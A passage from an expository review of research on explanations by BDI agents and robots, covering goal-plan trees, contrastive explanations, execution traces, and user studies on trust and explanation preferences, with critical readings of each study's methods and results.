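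Choosing the wrong goal type can also bring back the error in the broken lift example, where the porter plan comes first and the robot never checks the lift. With a *one* goal, the algorithm lists "the lift was out of order" among the reasons because it reports every option whose condition failed. With a *sone* goal, it leaves the lift out because the lift comes after the porter. The algorithm can't detect a wrong type because it assumes the tree correctly describes how the agent chooses.

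Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge the same gap in *Ex-Plan*, a related method for answering contrastive questions. They write that when several plans are applicable, the agent's platform must record why it selected one, for instance because of its order or priority. Without this record, their method can explain why a plan was blocked but not always why the agent preferred one applicable plan to another.

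### Adding values to the tree

To remedy this, Winikoff and colleagues store the reasons for a preference in the tree. They follow *No Pizza for You*, in which Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues designed BDI agents that select plans according to values. In the coffee example, the designer labels each option with its effects on coffee quality, cost and distance from the agent's starting point, and states which of these attributes matter most.

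With these labels, the algorithm can explain why the agent preferred an option. If quality matters most, it reports that the shop "has the best quality of coffee" and that this is the most important attribute. If the agent chose the kitchen even though quality usually comes first, it can report that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

The labels don't guarantee a balanced answer. In another of Winikoff and colleagues' examples, quality and price matter equally to the agent, and distance matters less. The agent starts near the shop and goes there, and the program explains that the shop has better quality and is closer than the other options. It doesn't mention the shop's one disadvantage, its price, even though price matters more than distance.

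The remedy also requires a lot of work from the designer, who has to choose the attributes, rank them, and rate every option on each one. Some ratings depend on the situation, as the distance does here. If the agent acts for someone else, it should use that person's ranking, which it may have to guess.

The agent must also use these values when it chooses. If the robot takes the first plan on its list and uses the values only for explanations, they are a separate explanation model, with the same weaknesses as the hand-written descriptions in the Army's simulations. A designer could rate the lift as faster, and the robot would say it took the lift to save time, even though it took the lift because that plan came first. Someone could test for this by changing the ratings so that the porter is faster and checking whether the robot's choice changes.

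Values could also improve how an agent reports excluded options. An agent that prefers kitchen coffee to office coffee would have gone to the kitchen even if Ann had been in her office, but it would still cite her absence as a reason under the 2026 definition. A program with access to the agent's values could work out which option the agent would have chosen if Ann had been in, and leave out her absence if it made no difference. This would be a simple version of Debrief's replay.

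### Which explanations people ranked highest

Winikoff and his colleagues tested the valuings in two surveys before the 2026 experiment. In the first, 109 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read about the coffee scenario, learned where the agent had gone, and ranked five explanations. The two highest-ranked explanations both contained a valuing. One combined it with beliefs, as in "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money." The other was a specific comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop." Both ranked above beliefs alone and above a goal with an enabling belief, the combination Harbers had proposed.

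The vague valuing "This is the best possible coffee available", given without any beliefs, came last in two of the three groups. In the third group, where the agent had gone to the shop, it was a good explanation.

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports the second survey. Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that knows they usually walk home, cycle or take the bus. One day, SAM unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket, and they press a button marked "please explain". The longest of the five explanations said that no bicycle was available, that money was available, that the bus was the quickest way home and SAM believed speed mattered most to the user, that SAM had to buy a ticket before the user could take the bus, and that it wanted the user to be able to take the bus. The other four left out some of these elements.

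Participants ranked the combination of beliefs and a valuing highest. The full explanation and the valuing alone came next, and the two explanations without a valuing came last. Winikoff and Sidorenko estimated how much each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation. A valuing multiplied the odds by about 11, beliefs by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7. A link to a later step cut the odds by about two thirds, but only the longest explanation contained a link, so its length may have caused the drop.

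The large effect of the valuing is probably due in part to the scenario. The beliefs explain why SAM didn't suggest cycling and why it could buy a ticket, but only the valuing explains why it chose the bus over walking, which was still possible. People may have liked the valuing because it answered the question, and a valuing might matter less when the agent has only one option left.

Winikoff and Sidorenko found no sign that people prefer short explanations. The favourite explanation was longer than two of the others, and the researchers conclude that explanations with a single element, like those in Harbers and colleagues' studies, are too short. They also found that people who trusted technology in general tended to trust SAM more, with a correlation of 0.46 across 74 respondents. SAM was imaginary, so they could not test whether its stated reasons were the real ones.

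### A thousand random trees

In 2026, Winikoff measured how much shorter the contrastive answers are. He generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five items below each goal. He based these limits on the tree for the virtual cook by Broekens and colleagues. For every action in a tree, his program generated a course of events that included it, then computed the full explanation and the contrastive one for each valid foil.

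The foil shortened long explanations more than short ones. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed at roughly the same length, however long the full one was. Winikoff also found substantial reductions in two trees from a competition for BDI programs, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

These figures are for questions that name a foil. The program recorded the length of the answer for each foil separately, but not the length of the union of those answers, which it would give to a user who named no foil. The coffee example suggests that the savings for such a user could be much smaller.

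### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff then tested whether people prefer the shorter answers and whether the answers affect trust. He received 161 responses through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. He removed 30 for failed attention checks and 27 because two measures of the person's trust disagreed too much. This left 104 people, divided at random into three groups that received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

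Every participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each one, they said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they also answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred.

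| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a first responder | It was there with the supplies and had not yet delivered them | No clear preference |
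| Flew towards the depot | It was not at the depot and had no supplies | Opinions split |

In the spatula scenario, the program picked a foil that the user didn't have in mind. It explained why to use a spatula instead of tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't thought of tossing it. The charging station looks like a similar case. The drone said that it flew there "instead of charging the battery" because it hadn't arrived yet. Most people would rather know why it wasn't guiding the first responder as requested, and the full explanation included that reason, which was that its battery was low.

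The results for trust were clearer. The table gives the median trust in each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

(Winikoff gives the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two passages.) People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, and the group without explanations had a higher median than the group with full ones.

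In the spatula and charging station scenarios, people given full explanations were also significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. Confidence among people given contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from confidence among those given none, but it was higher than among those given full explanations in the first two pancake scenarios. The contrastive and full groups did not differ in how they rated the quality of the explanations or their level of detail.

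Each group had only about 35 people, and the experiment involved many statistical tests. With six scenarios, one or two differences could easily appear by chance. A strict correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, lowering it to about 0.008. The two results in which full explanations did worse than none have p-values of 0.010 and 0.012, so both would narrowly miss the corrected threshold. The difference in trust for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) is stronger evidence because there were only two systems to compare, while the difference for the drone (p = 0.04) is weaker.

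Winikoff treats higher averages as greater confidence, but the survey numbered the answers "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. He presumably renumbered them, though he doesn't say how, because an average of 2.85 would otherwise mean that nearly everyone was unsure whether a robot should fetch the ingredients for pancakes.

### Why longer explanations might lower trust

Winikoff suggests that explanations can reduce trust if they are too long or complex. For example, when the robot fully explains why it is fetching the ingredients, it says that it has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, wants to collect everything it needs, wants to make pancakes, and has all the ingredients at home. Every part of this is correct, but a person who hears it may start to doubt the robot. Winikoff also cites work by Frank Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made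 people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

Another possible cause is a mistake in the full explanations. In the last two scenarios, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations refer to "a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive explanations don't mention the task, so they don't contain the mistake. Participants in the full group read the mistake shortly before answering the longer questions about the drone, and any who noticed it had good reason to trust the drone less. This can't explain the results for the pancake robot, or the lower confidence in the charging scenario, which came before the mistake.

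### Is lower confidence a failure?

Winikoff wants explanations to support *appropriate* trust, meaning that people trust a system as much as it deserves. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. He counts the higher trust as a success because the systems in his scenarios were trustworthy.

By that standard, the lower confidence in the spatula scenario is a failure, because reading a correct explanation made people less sure that the robot did what it should in this case. The first side of the pancake was ready and the robot had a spatula, so it was right to flip the pancake.

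Trust in the system as a whole is different because an explanation can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in a single action. The drone's full explanation for flying to the charging station includes "I have not received any new requests". A careful reader might infer that a new request could have kept the drone in the air with a low battery. If so, a little less trust would be appropriate, even though the drone did the right thing this time.

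The experiment can't separate these possibilities because none of its scenarios included a system acting wrongly. An explanation that made people trust every machine more, including faulty ones, would have done well in it. Taylor and colleagues' test of VISTA included simulated pilots with real errors, so it was better suited to showing whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones.

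A similar test for the pancake robot would need a second robot that flips the pancake whenever it has a spatula, without checking whether the first side is ready. If the first side were ready, both robots would behave identically. If asked why they used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake, both would truthfully answer "because I have a spatula". Only the full explanation would differ, since the careful robot would mention that the first side was ready. An attentive person could therefore find the fault from the full explanation, but not from the shorter kind of answer, which earned more trust.

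## Robots and software that explain themselves from execution traces

Winikoff's algorithm gives correct answers only if the goal-plan tree accurately describes how the agent chooses. Another approach is to record each choice while the program runs and search that trace for the answer. Researchers first did this to help programmers find mistakes, and later adapted it for people who use robots but don't program them.

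### A button for questioning robots

By 2019, several researchers and organizations had called for robots to have a "why did you do that?" button. They included Turner, in the book *Robot Rules*, and an ethics initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' association. That year, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues presented a prototype of the software behind such a button in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*. The prototype explains the behavior of agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language.

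A Gwendolen plan has the form

e : {g} ← ds

where e is the trigger, g is the condition of use (the "guard") and ds is the list of steps. A robot can have several intentions at once and work on them in turn, one step at a time. If several plans fit, it selects the first one in the program by default.

The program adds an event to the trace whenever it

- creates, selects or changes an intention,
- finds that a plan's guard is true,
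- lists the applicable plans and selects one, or
- performs an action.

Each intention has a number, which helps the program avoid attributing an action to a plan from the wrong intention. Winikoff's earlier system for the language AgentSpeak didn't need the numbers, because it assumed that an agent finishes one plan before starting anything else.

### Why did the robot lift the rubble?

In one of Koeman and colleagues' examples, the user asks why a robot performed the action "lift_rubble". Suppose the robot did this under the following plan:

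hold rubble : {at(5,5)} ← lift_rubble

This means that if the robot has the goal of holding rubble and believes it is at position (5,5), it lifts the rubble. To answer the question, the program works backwards through the trace. At each step, it looks for the most recent earlier event that fits one of these rules:

| Question | Answer in the trace |
|---|---|
| Why this action? | The robot selected a plan that contains the action |
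| Why this plan? | The plan's guard was true, and its trigger had occurred in the same intention |
| Why this goal? | A selected plan included adopting the goal, or the robot started with it |
| Why this belief? | The robot perceived it, a selected plan added it, or the robot started with it |

The program first finds that the robot selected the rubble plan. It then finds that the robot believed it was at (5,5) and had the goal of holding rubble. The explanation stops there by default, but the user can click the belief to ask "why do you believe at(5,5)?" If the belief came from the robot's sensors, the answer is that the robot perceived it. A question about the goal may lead back to the start of the program, where a programmer gave the robot that goal.

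The trace would be hard for a user to read. In one sample, it has seven entries for the robot adopting the goal of holding rubble and selecting the intention again, and only one of them shows that the robot added the goal. Winikoff's system explains a later step of a plan partly by the success of the steps before it. Koeman and colleagues also leave out these earlier steps, because they thought end users would not usually count them as part of the explanation.

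Finally, the program uses a dictionary to turn its internal terms into English. For example, a developer can specify that "state(X)" means "the robot is in state X". As with the goal names in Harbers and colleagues' trees, the robot would behave the same way if the dictionary were wrong.

### Plans that the answer doesn't mention

The trace records a guard only when it is true. Suppose the parcel robot is written in Gwendolen, with the lift plan first, and the lift is out of order. Only the porter plan qualifies, so pressing the button gives the explanation that the robot had a parcel to deliver and believed the porter was on duty. This is correct, but it omits the broken lift, which is probably what the user wanted to know. A program could use the trace to reconstruct the robot's beliefs and recheck the lift plan's guard, but the prototype doesn't support "why not" questions.

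When several plans qualify, the trace contains more of the reason for the choice than the button's answer does. Koeman and colleagues also traced a program, written in another language, for a small robot called Pi2Go. When someone presses the switch on its side, two plans qualify, one that stops the program and one that prints a reading from the obstacle sensor. The trace lists both plans and shows that the robot selected the first. Under the button's rules, the answer would include only the pressed switch, although the order of the plans probably mattered too. A developer can still find the second plan in the trace, and the button's answer doesn't contain an invented preference, as explanations from Winikoff's method can.

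Koeman and colleagues did not formally evaluate the prototype. They tried it on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a path according to the wind and the acceptable risk. The program's developers looked at the explanations and confirmed that they would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting offshore structures. None of these intended users took part. The developers could judge whether the explanations matched their understanding of the program, but because they already knew how it worked, they could not easily judge whether a newcomer would understand the explanations.

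### Debugging as explanation

The button developed from tools for programmers. Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, argues that a programmer who sees unexpected behaviour has to explain it to find the defect. Andrew Ko and Brad Myers had already built Whyline, which answers "why did" and "why didn't" questions about the output of Java programs, and found that it helped developers debug failures substantially faster. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions*, adapted their approach to AgentSpeak and demonstrated it on a scenario.

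A debugger that hid a program's faults would be useless, whereas the Army's developers could remove the explanations that exposed their squads' departures from doctrine and still have a usable training game. Programmers can also check a debugger's explanation by changing the code and running the program again. The makers of debugging tools therefore have a strong reason to make explanations faithful, which developers lack when they test only whether users like the explanations.

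Explanations are especially useful for finding out why an agent did something it shouldn't have. Koeman (2019), in *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents*, reports that automated tests of programs in the BDI language GOAL often pointed to the faulty code (in about 77% of the failures in one set of programs). But the faults behind wrongly performed actions were hard to locate, and he suggests that tools that explain those actions might help.

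Programmers can't always investigate a failure by running the program again, because the same agents may behave differently the next time. Koeman therefore recorded enough of each run to reconstruct any earlier state. He compared several ways of doing this with four agents in the computer game Unreal Tournament:

| What the trace stored | Decision cycles in one minute | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
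| Changes of state and the places in the code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Storing only the changes slowed the agents by about 10%, compared with about 90% for storing every state. The game keeps running while a slow agent is still computing, so heavy tracing could change the behaviour the programmer is trying to explain.

To check for this, Koeman ran students' programs for Blocks World for Teams, 84 with one agent and 42 with three, both with and without tracing. In almost 23,000 runs, he found the same failures either way. The single agents repeated their failures on every run, but the teams needed an average of 11 runs to show all of theirs, and a few needed as many as 300. Tracing made no statistically significant difference to the number of runs needed (p = 0.43), although Koeman excluded a few extreme cases that took more than 500 runs.

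This is good evidence that tracing itself does little harm, at least in a fairly static game. It doesn't show whether explanations based on the traces help programmers, which would require a comparison like Ko and Myers's. Koeman and colleagues reused the method for the button but gave no new measurements of its speed.

### One refused beer, described three ways

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a single log to produce different explanations for developers, designers and end users. The tool works with JaCaMo, a platform for multi-agent systems in which programmers write the agents in the BDI language Jason.

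Each level has its own set of events, a rule for linking an event to the events that explain it, and, above the lowest level, a rule for building events from those below. For example, if the log records that the agent selected a plan and then created an intention, the designers' account combines the two entries into one event, a new intention to pursue the goal with that plan. If the agent removed a belief and added another in its place, the designers read that it updated the belief.

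The main example is a robot that fetches beer from the fridge for its owner. It orders more when the beer runs out, and has to obey a daily limit of ten. When it refuses to bring another, the three accounts describe the refusal as follows:

| Account | Event | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The robot sent the owner a message about the limit | It had the goal that the owner has a beer |
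| Designers | The robot told the owner "too_much(beer)" | It had an intention to handle the failure of that goal, using the plan "too_much_beer" |
| End users | The robot refused to deliver the beer | It had verified that the daily limit ruled out the request |

The developers' account covers the whole episode in twelve entries, including the plan's condition that the owner has had too many beers. The designers' account leaves out the condition and gives only the plan's name. The name is enough if it is "too_much_beer", but the prototype's screen output shows the plan as "p__3", so the explanation doesn't mention the limit.

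The account for end users includes the limit again, but somebody has to write the rule that adds it. Under the rule in Yan and colleagues' example, a robot that drops the goal and turns to the plan "too_much_beer" has refused because of the daily limit. Like the hand-written descriptions in the Army's simulations, this rule can go out of date when a programmer changes the plan. The prototype doesn't produce the end users' account yet, so it exists only as an example on paper.

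The higher levels can also hide oddities that a developer would want to see. The developers' log ends with an entry marking the goal as achieved, although the owner got no beer, presumably because the plan for refusing ran to its end. If the program followed the published rules for building the designers' account, that account could include both a statement that the robot couldn't accomplish the goal and a statement that it did. The end users' account leaves the goal out, so it doesn't contain this contradiction.

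The printed program also serves one beer too many. It refuses only if the number of beers already drunk is greater than ten, so the owner gets an eleventh before the robot says it may not give more than ten a day. The explanation of the refusal given to end users would look normal. A developer could discover the error by counting deliveries in the log, but would have to read the code to find its cause.

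### Two planted bugs

Yan and colleagues demonstrate the developers' account on two bugs that they put into the beer robot. In the first, they removed the step that opens the fridge. The ordinary error output reports that the robot failed to achieve its goal, amid a long printout of the program's internal state. The account states more clearly that the robot tried to get the beer, that this action failed, and that the robot therefore gave up the goal. It doesn't mention that the fridge was closed, because the agent has no information about why an action in the outside world failed, so the developer still has to work that out.

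In the second, they removed the line that records beer in the fridge after a delivery, and the robot ordered more. The account shows that the robot selected a plan that applies only when no beer is available, which points almost directly to the missing line.

The same bug would produce a false statement for end users. In Yan and colleagues' example of an explanation for end users, the robot ordered new stock because the owner asked for a beer and none was available. But there was beer in the fridge, and the robot only lacked the belief that there was. "The robot had no record of any beer in the fridge" would be correct and would give the owner a better idea of what was wrong.

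These demonstrations show how a developer might use the tool, but the people who interpreted the accounts had also planted the bugs, so they knew what to look for. Yan and colleagues had not yet tested the tool with users and report no measurements of whether it saves time or helps people find faults. Like the button, the tool doesn't answer "why not" questions.

### When an accurate log gives the wrong reason

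A program can link the wrong entries in a correct trace. To explain an action to developers, Yan and colleagues use a rule that finds the nearest earlier entry in which the robot created a goal as part of the same intention. The plan for fetching a beer starts with the subgoal of being at the fridge, and once there, the robot opens the fridge and takes out a beer. The rule would therefore link opening the fridge to the goal of being at the fridge instead of the goal of fetching a beer.

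The last goal the robot created before opening the fridge was to be at the fridge. Taken literally, the rule therefore gives this as the reason, even though the robot had already achieved that goal. Yan and colleagues intend the answer to be getting the owner a beer. The log also records when a goal ends, so a program could avoid the mistake by skipping goals that have ended. Koeman and colleagues' rule avoids it here because it looks for a plan that contains the action, and the plan for going to the fridge doesn't include opening it.

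A developer who reads "I opened the fridge because I wanted to be at the fridge" will notice that something is wrong. A wrong goal might seem reasonable if the action were less familiar.

### Why the plans are the way they are

Like a trace of MYCIN's rules, a BDI trace shows which plan an agent selected, but not why somebody wrote it that way. If a user asks why the robot lifts rubble without first checking for people, a developer can see that the plan contains no such check, but not whether the programmer knew the area was empty or forgot about people.

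*Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a project page for the GOAL language, notes that answering a "why not" question may also require the designers' reasons for rejecting an alternative. Developers can record these reasons separately from the code, as VISTA's developers did.

### Perception and false beliefs

The trace also contains little information about parts of a robot that work differently from the BDI program. In the robots Koeman and colleagues have in mind, the BDI program makes the high-level decisions, while other software may handle tasks such as recognizing objects in camera images, often with a neural network trained on examples.

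Suppose such a network misclassifies a rolled-up sleeping bag as rubble, and the robot lifts it. The trace shows that the robot perceived rubble and selected a plan for lifting it. This explains the decision faithfully, but the button's chain of reasons stops at the perception, so an investigator could not learn from it why the network classified the bag as rubble. If the trace also stored the camera image, the investigator could at least see the mistake, but explaining it would require a separate study of the network.

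Even without a learned component, the trace can show where a belief came from but not whether it was true. In an earlier version of their tool, described in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (2023), Yan and colleagues had the agent speak in the first person and distinguish what it perceived, what another agent told it, and what it had noted for itself. An investigator then knows which source to check, since a sensor or another agent can be wrong.

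The oil rig aircraft, for example, might choose a narrow path because its wind gauge shows a light breeze when the wind is strong. The explanation would correctly trace the path to the plan and the plan to the belief about the wind, even though that belief was false. To discover the error, someone would have to compare the belief with a separate record. A simulator can provide a reliable record because it determines what is true, but on an oil rig the record would have to come from another instrument, which might also be wrong. Yan and colleagues plan to include the agents' surroundings in their explanations, which could help with cases like the closed fridge.

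## Choosing what to tell users of robots and health assistants

A goal tree or a trace usually contains more reasons for an action than a user wants to hear. A programmer looking for a fault may read them all, but a robot that talks to people at home has to choose when to explain itself and which reasons to give. Researchers have mostly made these choices by asking people which explanations they find useful.

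### The robot that opens the dishwasher first

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a user who asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to go there first. Instead, it drives to the dishwasher and opens it.

The researchers surveyed 33 students and academics to find out when people want an explanation and what it should contain. Participants saw a picture of the kitchen and read at least three of six scenarios in which the robot did something they would probably not expect. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six explanations were.

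Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the published model uses the raw ratings, it predicts that 42% of people who are not at all surprised want an explanation, rising to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at 3. The estimate is based on 120 responses, several from each person. Wang and colleagues don't mention adjusting for these repeated responses, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

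| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action | 1.53 |

A key contextual factor is a belief or condition behind the robot's current plan, such as the dishwasher being closed. Explanations that stated the high-level goal, such as "I want to put the cups in the dishwasher," probably scored badly because they only repeated what the user had just told the robot to do.

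The researchers chose the "key" factors themselves when they wrote the explanations, so the ratings show that people like a short explanation when someone has already picked the right facts. A robot has to pick the facts itself, and Wang and colleagues propose two algorithms for this.

### When to explain and what to include

The first algorithm decides when to explain. It uses a table of the actions the user expects to follow each action. For example, a user who sees the robot open a door expects it to go through. When the robot adopts a plan, the algorithm checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the second action is not on the list for the first, the robot explains it and adds it to the list.

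A developer can start with an empty table, so the robot explains every step the first time, or fill in the obvious pairs beforehand. Each user can have a separate table, because the person who ordered the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, but somebody else in the house may not.

In the dishwasher example, the user expects a trip to the table, so the trip to the dishwasher should trigger an explanation. As printed, the algorithm compares only actions within one plan, so it would never check a plan's first action. A working version would also have to compare that action with the robot's previous one.

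The table records which action the robot explained, but not the reason it gave. Suppose the robot later goes to the dishwasher first because the dishwasher is leaking. The table already lists this trip as expected, so the robot doesn't explain it, even though the user has never heard this reason.

The second algorithm chooses the content. The robot's plan for storing a cup includes a smaller plan for opening the dishwasher if necessary. To explain the trip, the program goes through three steps:

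1. It collects the conditions of the current plan and of every plan above it. One of them is that the dishwasher is closed.
2. It looks ahead from the surprising action to the first action that changes one of these conditions. Driving to the dishwasher doesn't change any, but opening the door does.
3. It returns the conditions and the actions up to that point.

Written as a formula, the explanation of action aᵢ is

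E(aᵢ) = (Γᵢ, (aᵢ, …, aₖ))

where Γᵢ is the set of conditions and aₖ is the first action that changes one of them. In English, the robot could say "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." (The paper's formula for Γᵢ includes only the plans above the current one, which could leave out the closed door. The accompanying text includes the current plan as well.)

This answer doesn't fully resolve the user's confusion. A closed door explains why the robot has to open the dishwasher at some point, but not why it does so before fetching the cups. One of the survey's longer sample explanations includes the missing fact that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding items. The algorithm would include this only if a programmer had made it a condition of a plan. The algorithm doesn't collect the preconditions of actions, so it would miss this fact if the programmer had instead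 made free hands a precondition of the action "open door".

Wang and colleagues built a simulated household robot in Jason to show that the algorithms work in a BDI program. They did not ask users to rate the robot's explanations, so the score of 4.38 is for sentences that people wrote.

### Goals and beliefs for children with diabetes

In the kitchen survey, a goal was nearly the least useful thing the robot could mention. Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, found a preference for goals in a different setting, a project that used the small humanoid robot Nao, and an animated version of it on a tablet, to help children manage type 1 diabetes.

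At a camp for children with diabetes, Kaptein tested explanations on 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents of children at the camp. The robot described nine things it had done for an imaginary boy called Jimmy and offered two explanations for each, one giving the action's enabling belief and the other its parent goal. For example, the robot had told Jimmy to take dextrose, a sugar, during a "hypo" (an episode of low blood sugar). The belief was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him how to cope with hypos.

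Participants chose the explanation that better helped them understand the action. The median child chose the goal in six of the nine scenarios and the median adult in seven, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). Kaptein suggests that adults may care more about the purpose of a lesson, or that children may be more motivated to see things from the robot's point of view.

A difference of one scenario in nine is a weak reason to build separate explanations for children and adults, especially since both groups preferred goals. The contrast with the kitchen survey probably has more to do with how informative the goals were. The goal of teaching Jimmy about hypos adds information to the instruction to take dextrose, but the goal of loading the dishwasher only repeats the order to load it.

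### Three months with an assistant that explains itself

Kaptein also tested whether explanations motivated children to use the assistant. In this study, first published as *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019), 48 Dutch and Italian children aged 6 to 14 took the tablet home for two and a half to three months.

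The assistant asked quiz questions, gave tips about diabetes and suggested tasks. Each child alternated between three versions, one of which gave no explanations. Another stated a goal plainly, telling the child "I want you to learn" how to recognize high blood sugar. The third expressed the same goal as an emotion, beginning "It would make me happy if you learn". In the second phase of the study, the program displayed four tasks when a child opened it and recommended the top one.

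| Version | Recommendations followed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 23% | 28% |
| Goal expressed as an emotion | 11% | 27% |
| Goal stated plainly | 7% | 15% |

Kaptein had expected explanations to make children follow more recommendations, but the children followed fewer. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), though the comparison included only 15 children. After correction for multiple tests, neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation. When Kaptein combined the two kinds in an additional test, children followed 9% of the recommendations with explanations and 23% of those without (p = 0.011). Explanations had no significant effect on how long children continued a quiz or how often they asked for another tip.

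Kaptein offers three possible reasons for the drop. Children may have skipped the longer text and chosen more randomly, they may have read it and decided they already knew the subject, or the explanation may have made them stubborn. Random choice fits the figures poorly, because a child who picks one of four tasks at random will choose the top one 25% of the time, which is close to the result without explanations and far above 9%. Random choice could explain the 9% only if the longer text also made children close the list more often, which counted as rejecting the recommendation.

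The second reason involves how the program chose what to say. A video could serve several learning goals, such as recognizing a hypo, talking to friends about diabetes and eating more vegetables. To keep the explanation short, the program gave only one, picked at random. If that goal was recognizing a hypo, a child who already knew how might sensibly turn down a video that would also have taught them something new.

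Kaptein included an emotional version because people use emotions to explain behaviour. In another of his experiments, people watched videos of a robot coping with a distressing situation, and about three quarters of their explanations included emotions. But he acknowledges that the assistant's explanations did not draw on any simulated emotional state. The program replaced "I want" with "It would make me happy" whichever goal it mentioned.

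### Which users want which explanation?

Harbers and colleagues recommended combining a goal with a belief but did not compare the combination with either one alone. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) made that comparison in a survey of 468 people in the UK, reported in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*. Participants read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot and rated one explanation of each action from 1 to 7. For example, the belief given for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime.

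Each participant rated seven explanations of each kind, so the total score for a kind could range from 7 to 49. The median was 42 for the combination, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for empty explanations, which only restated the action. The combination scored highest, or tied for highest, among 64% of participants. The scores for beliefs and goals did not differ significantly.

Kopecka and colleagues also tested whether these ratings depended on the user:

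- People with a positive attitude to the robot rated every kind of explanation more useful, even the empty ones.
- People who considered the robot more rational gave higher ratings to goals, beliefs and the combination.
- People who considered it more autonomous gave higher ratings to beliefs and the combination, but not to goals.
- Enjoyment of demanding thought made no significant difference.

To correct for a general tendency to rate explanations highly, the researchers subtracted each person's score for empty explanations from their other scores. Attitude, rationality and autonomy then no longer made a significant difference. People who usually explain behaviour as an interaction between person and situation found the combination more useful. People who attend to the whole picture rather than details found beliefs and the combination less useful.

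More anxious people also had lower adjusted scores for goals, beliefs and the combination. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that more anxious people may not want to engage with the robot's reasoning. The unadjusted scores offer little support for this, because anxiety had no significant effect on any of them. For beliefs, each point of anxiety lowered the adjusted score by 1.36, but 1.02 of that drop came from more anxious people rating the empty explanations higher.

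These effects are small compared with the 22-point difference between explanations that combine a goal with a belief and empty explanations. A designer who knows nothing about the user can therefore do well by giving both.

Tailoring explanations more closely also has a drawback. In *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024), the same three researchers report that preferences for explanations citing goals or beliefs also varied with gender, religion, education and political party. A robot that followed such preferences could give two members of a household different reasons for the same action because they vote differently. Both reasons might be true, but neither person would know what the other had heard.

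A robot's appearance also affects the explanations people expect from it. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people one of three household robots and asked how they would expect it to explain its actions. The more human the robot looked, the more often people expected it to mention what it wanted, thought or perceived. They rarely expected it to mention feelings, so the emotional explanations in Kaptein's experiment may be largely due to the distressing scene. A designer who followed these expectations might make the same program explain the same decision differently depending on the robot's body.

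A better way to shorten explanations is to leave out what the user already knows. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a kitchen robot that uses a language model to shorten its explanations based on what the user has learned. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the "core idea", but this doesn't guarantee that the shortened version contains the reason that mattered. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data.

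### When every sentence is true

Suppose a health assistant can use either a cartoon or a call with a diabetes nurse to teach a girl called Anna to recognize a hypo. It chooses the call if the nurse has a free appointment and the cartoon if she doesn't. This week the nurse is fully booked, so the assistant suggests the cartoon. When Anna's mother asks why, it answers, "I want Anna to learn how to recognize a hypo, and she doesn't know how yet."

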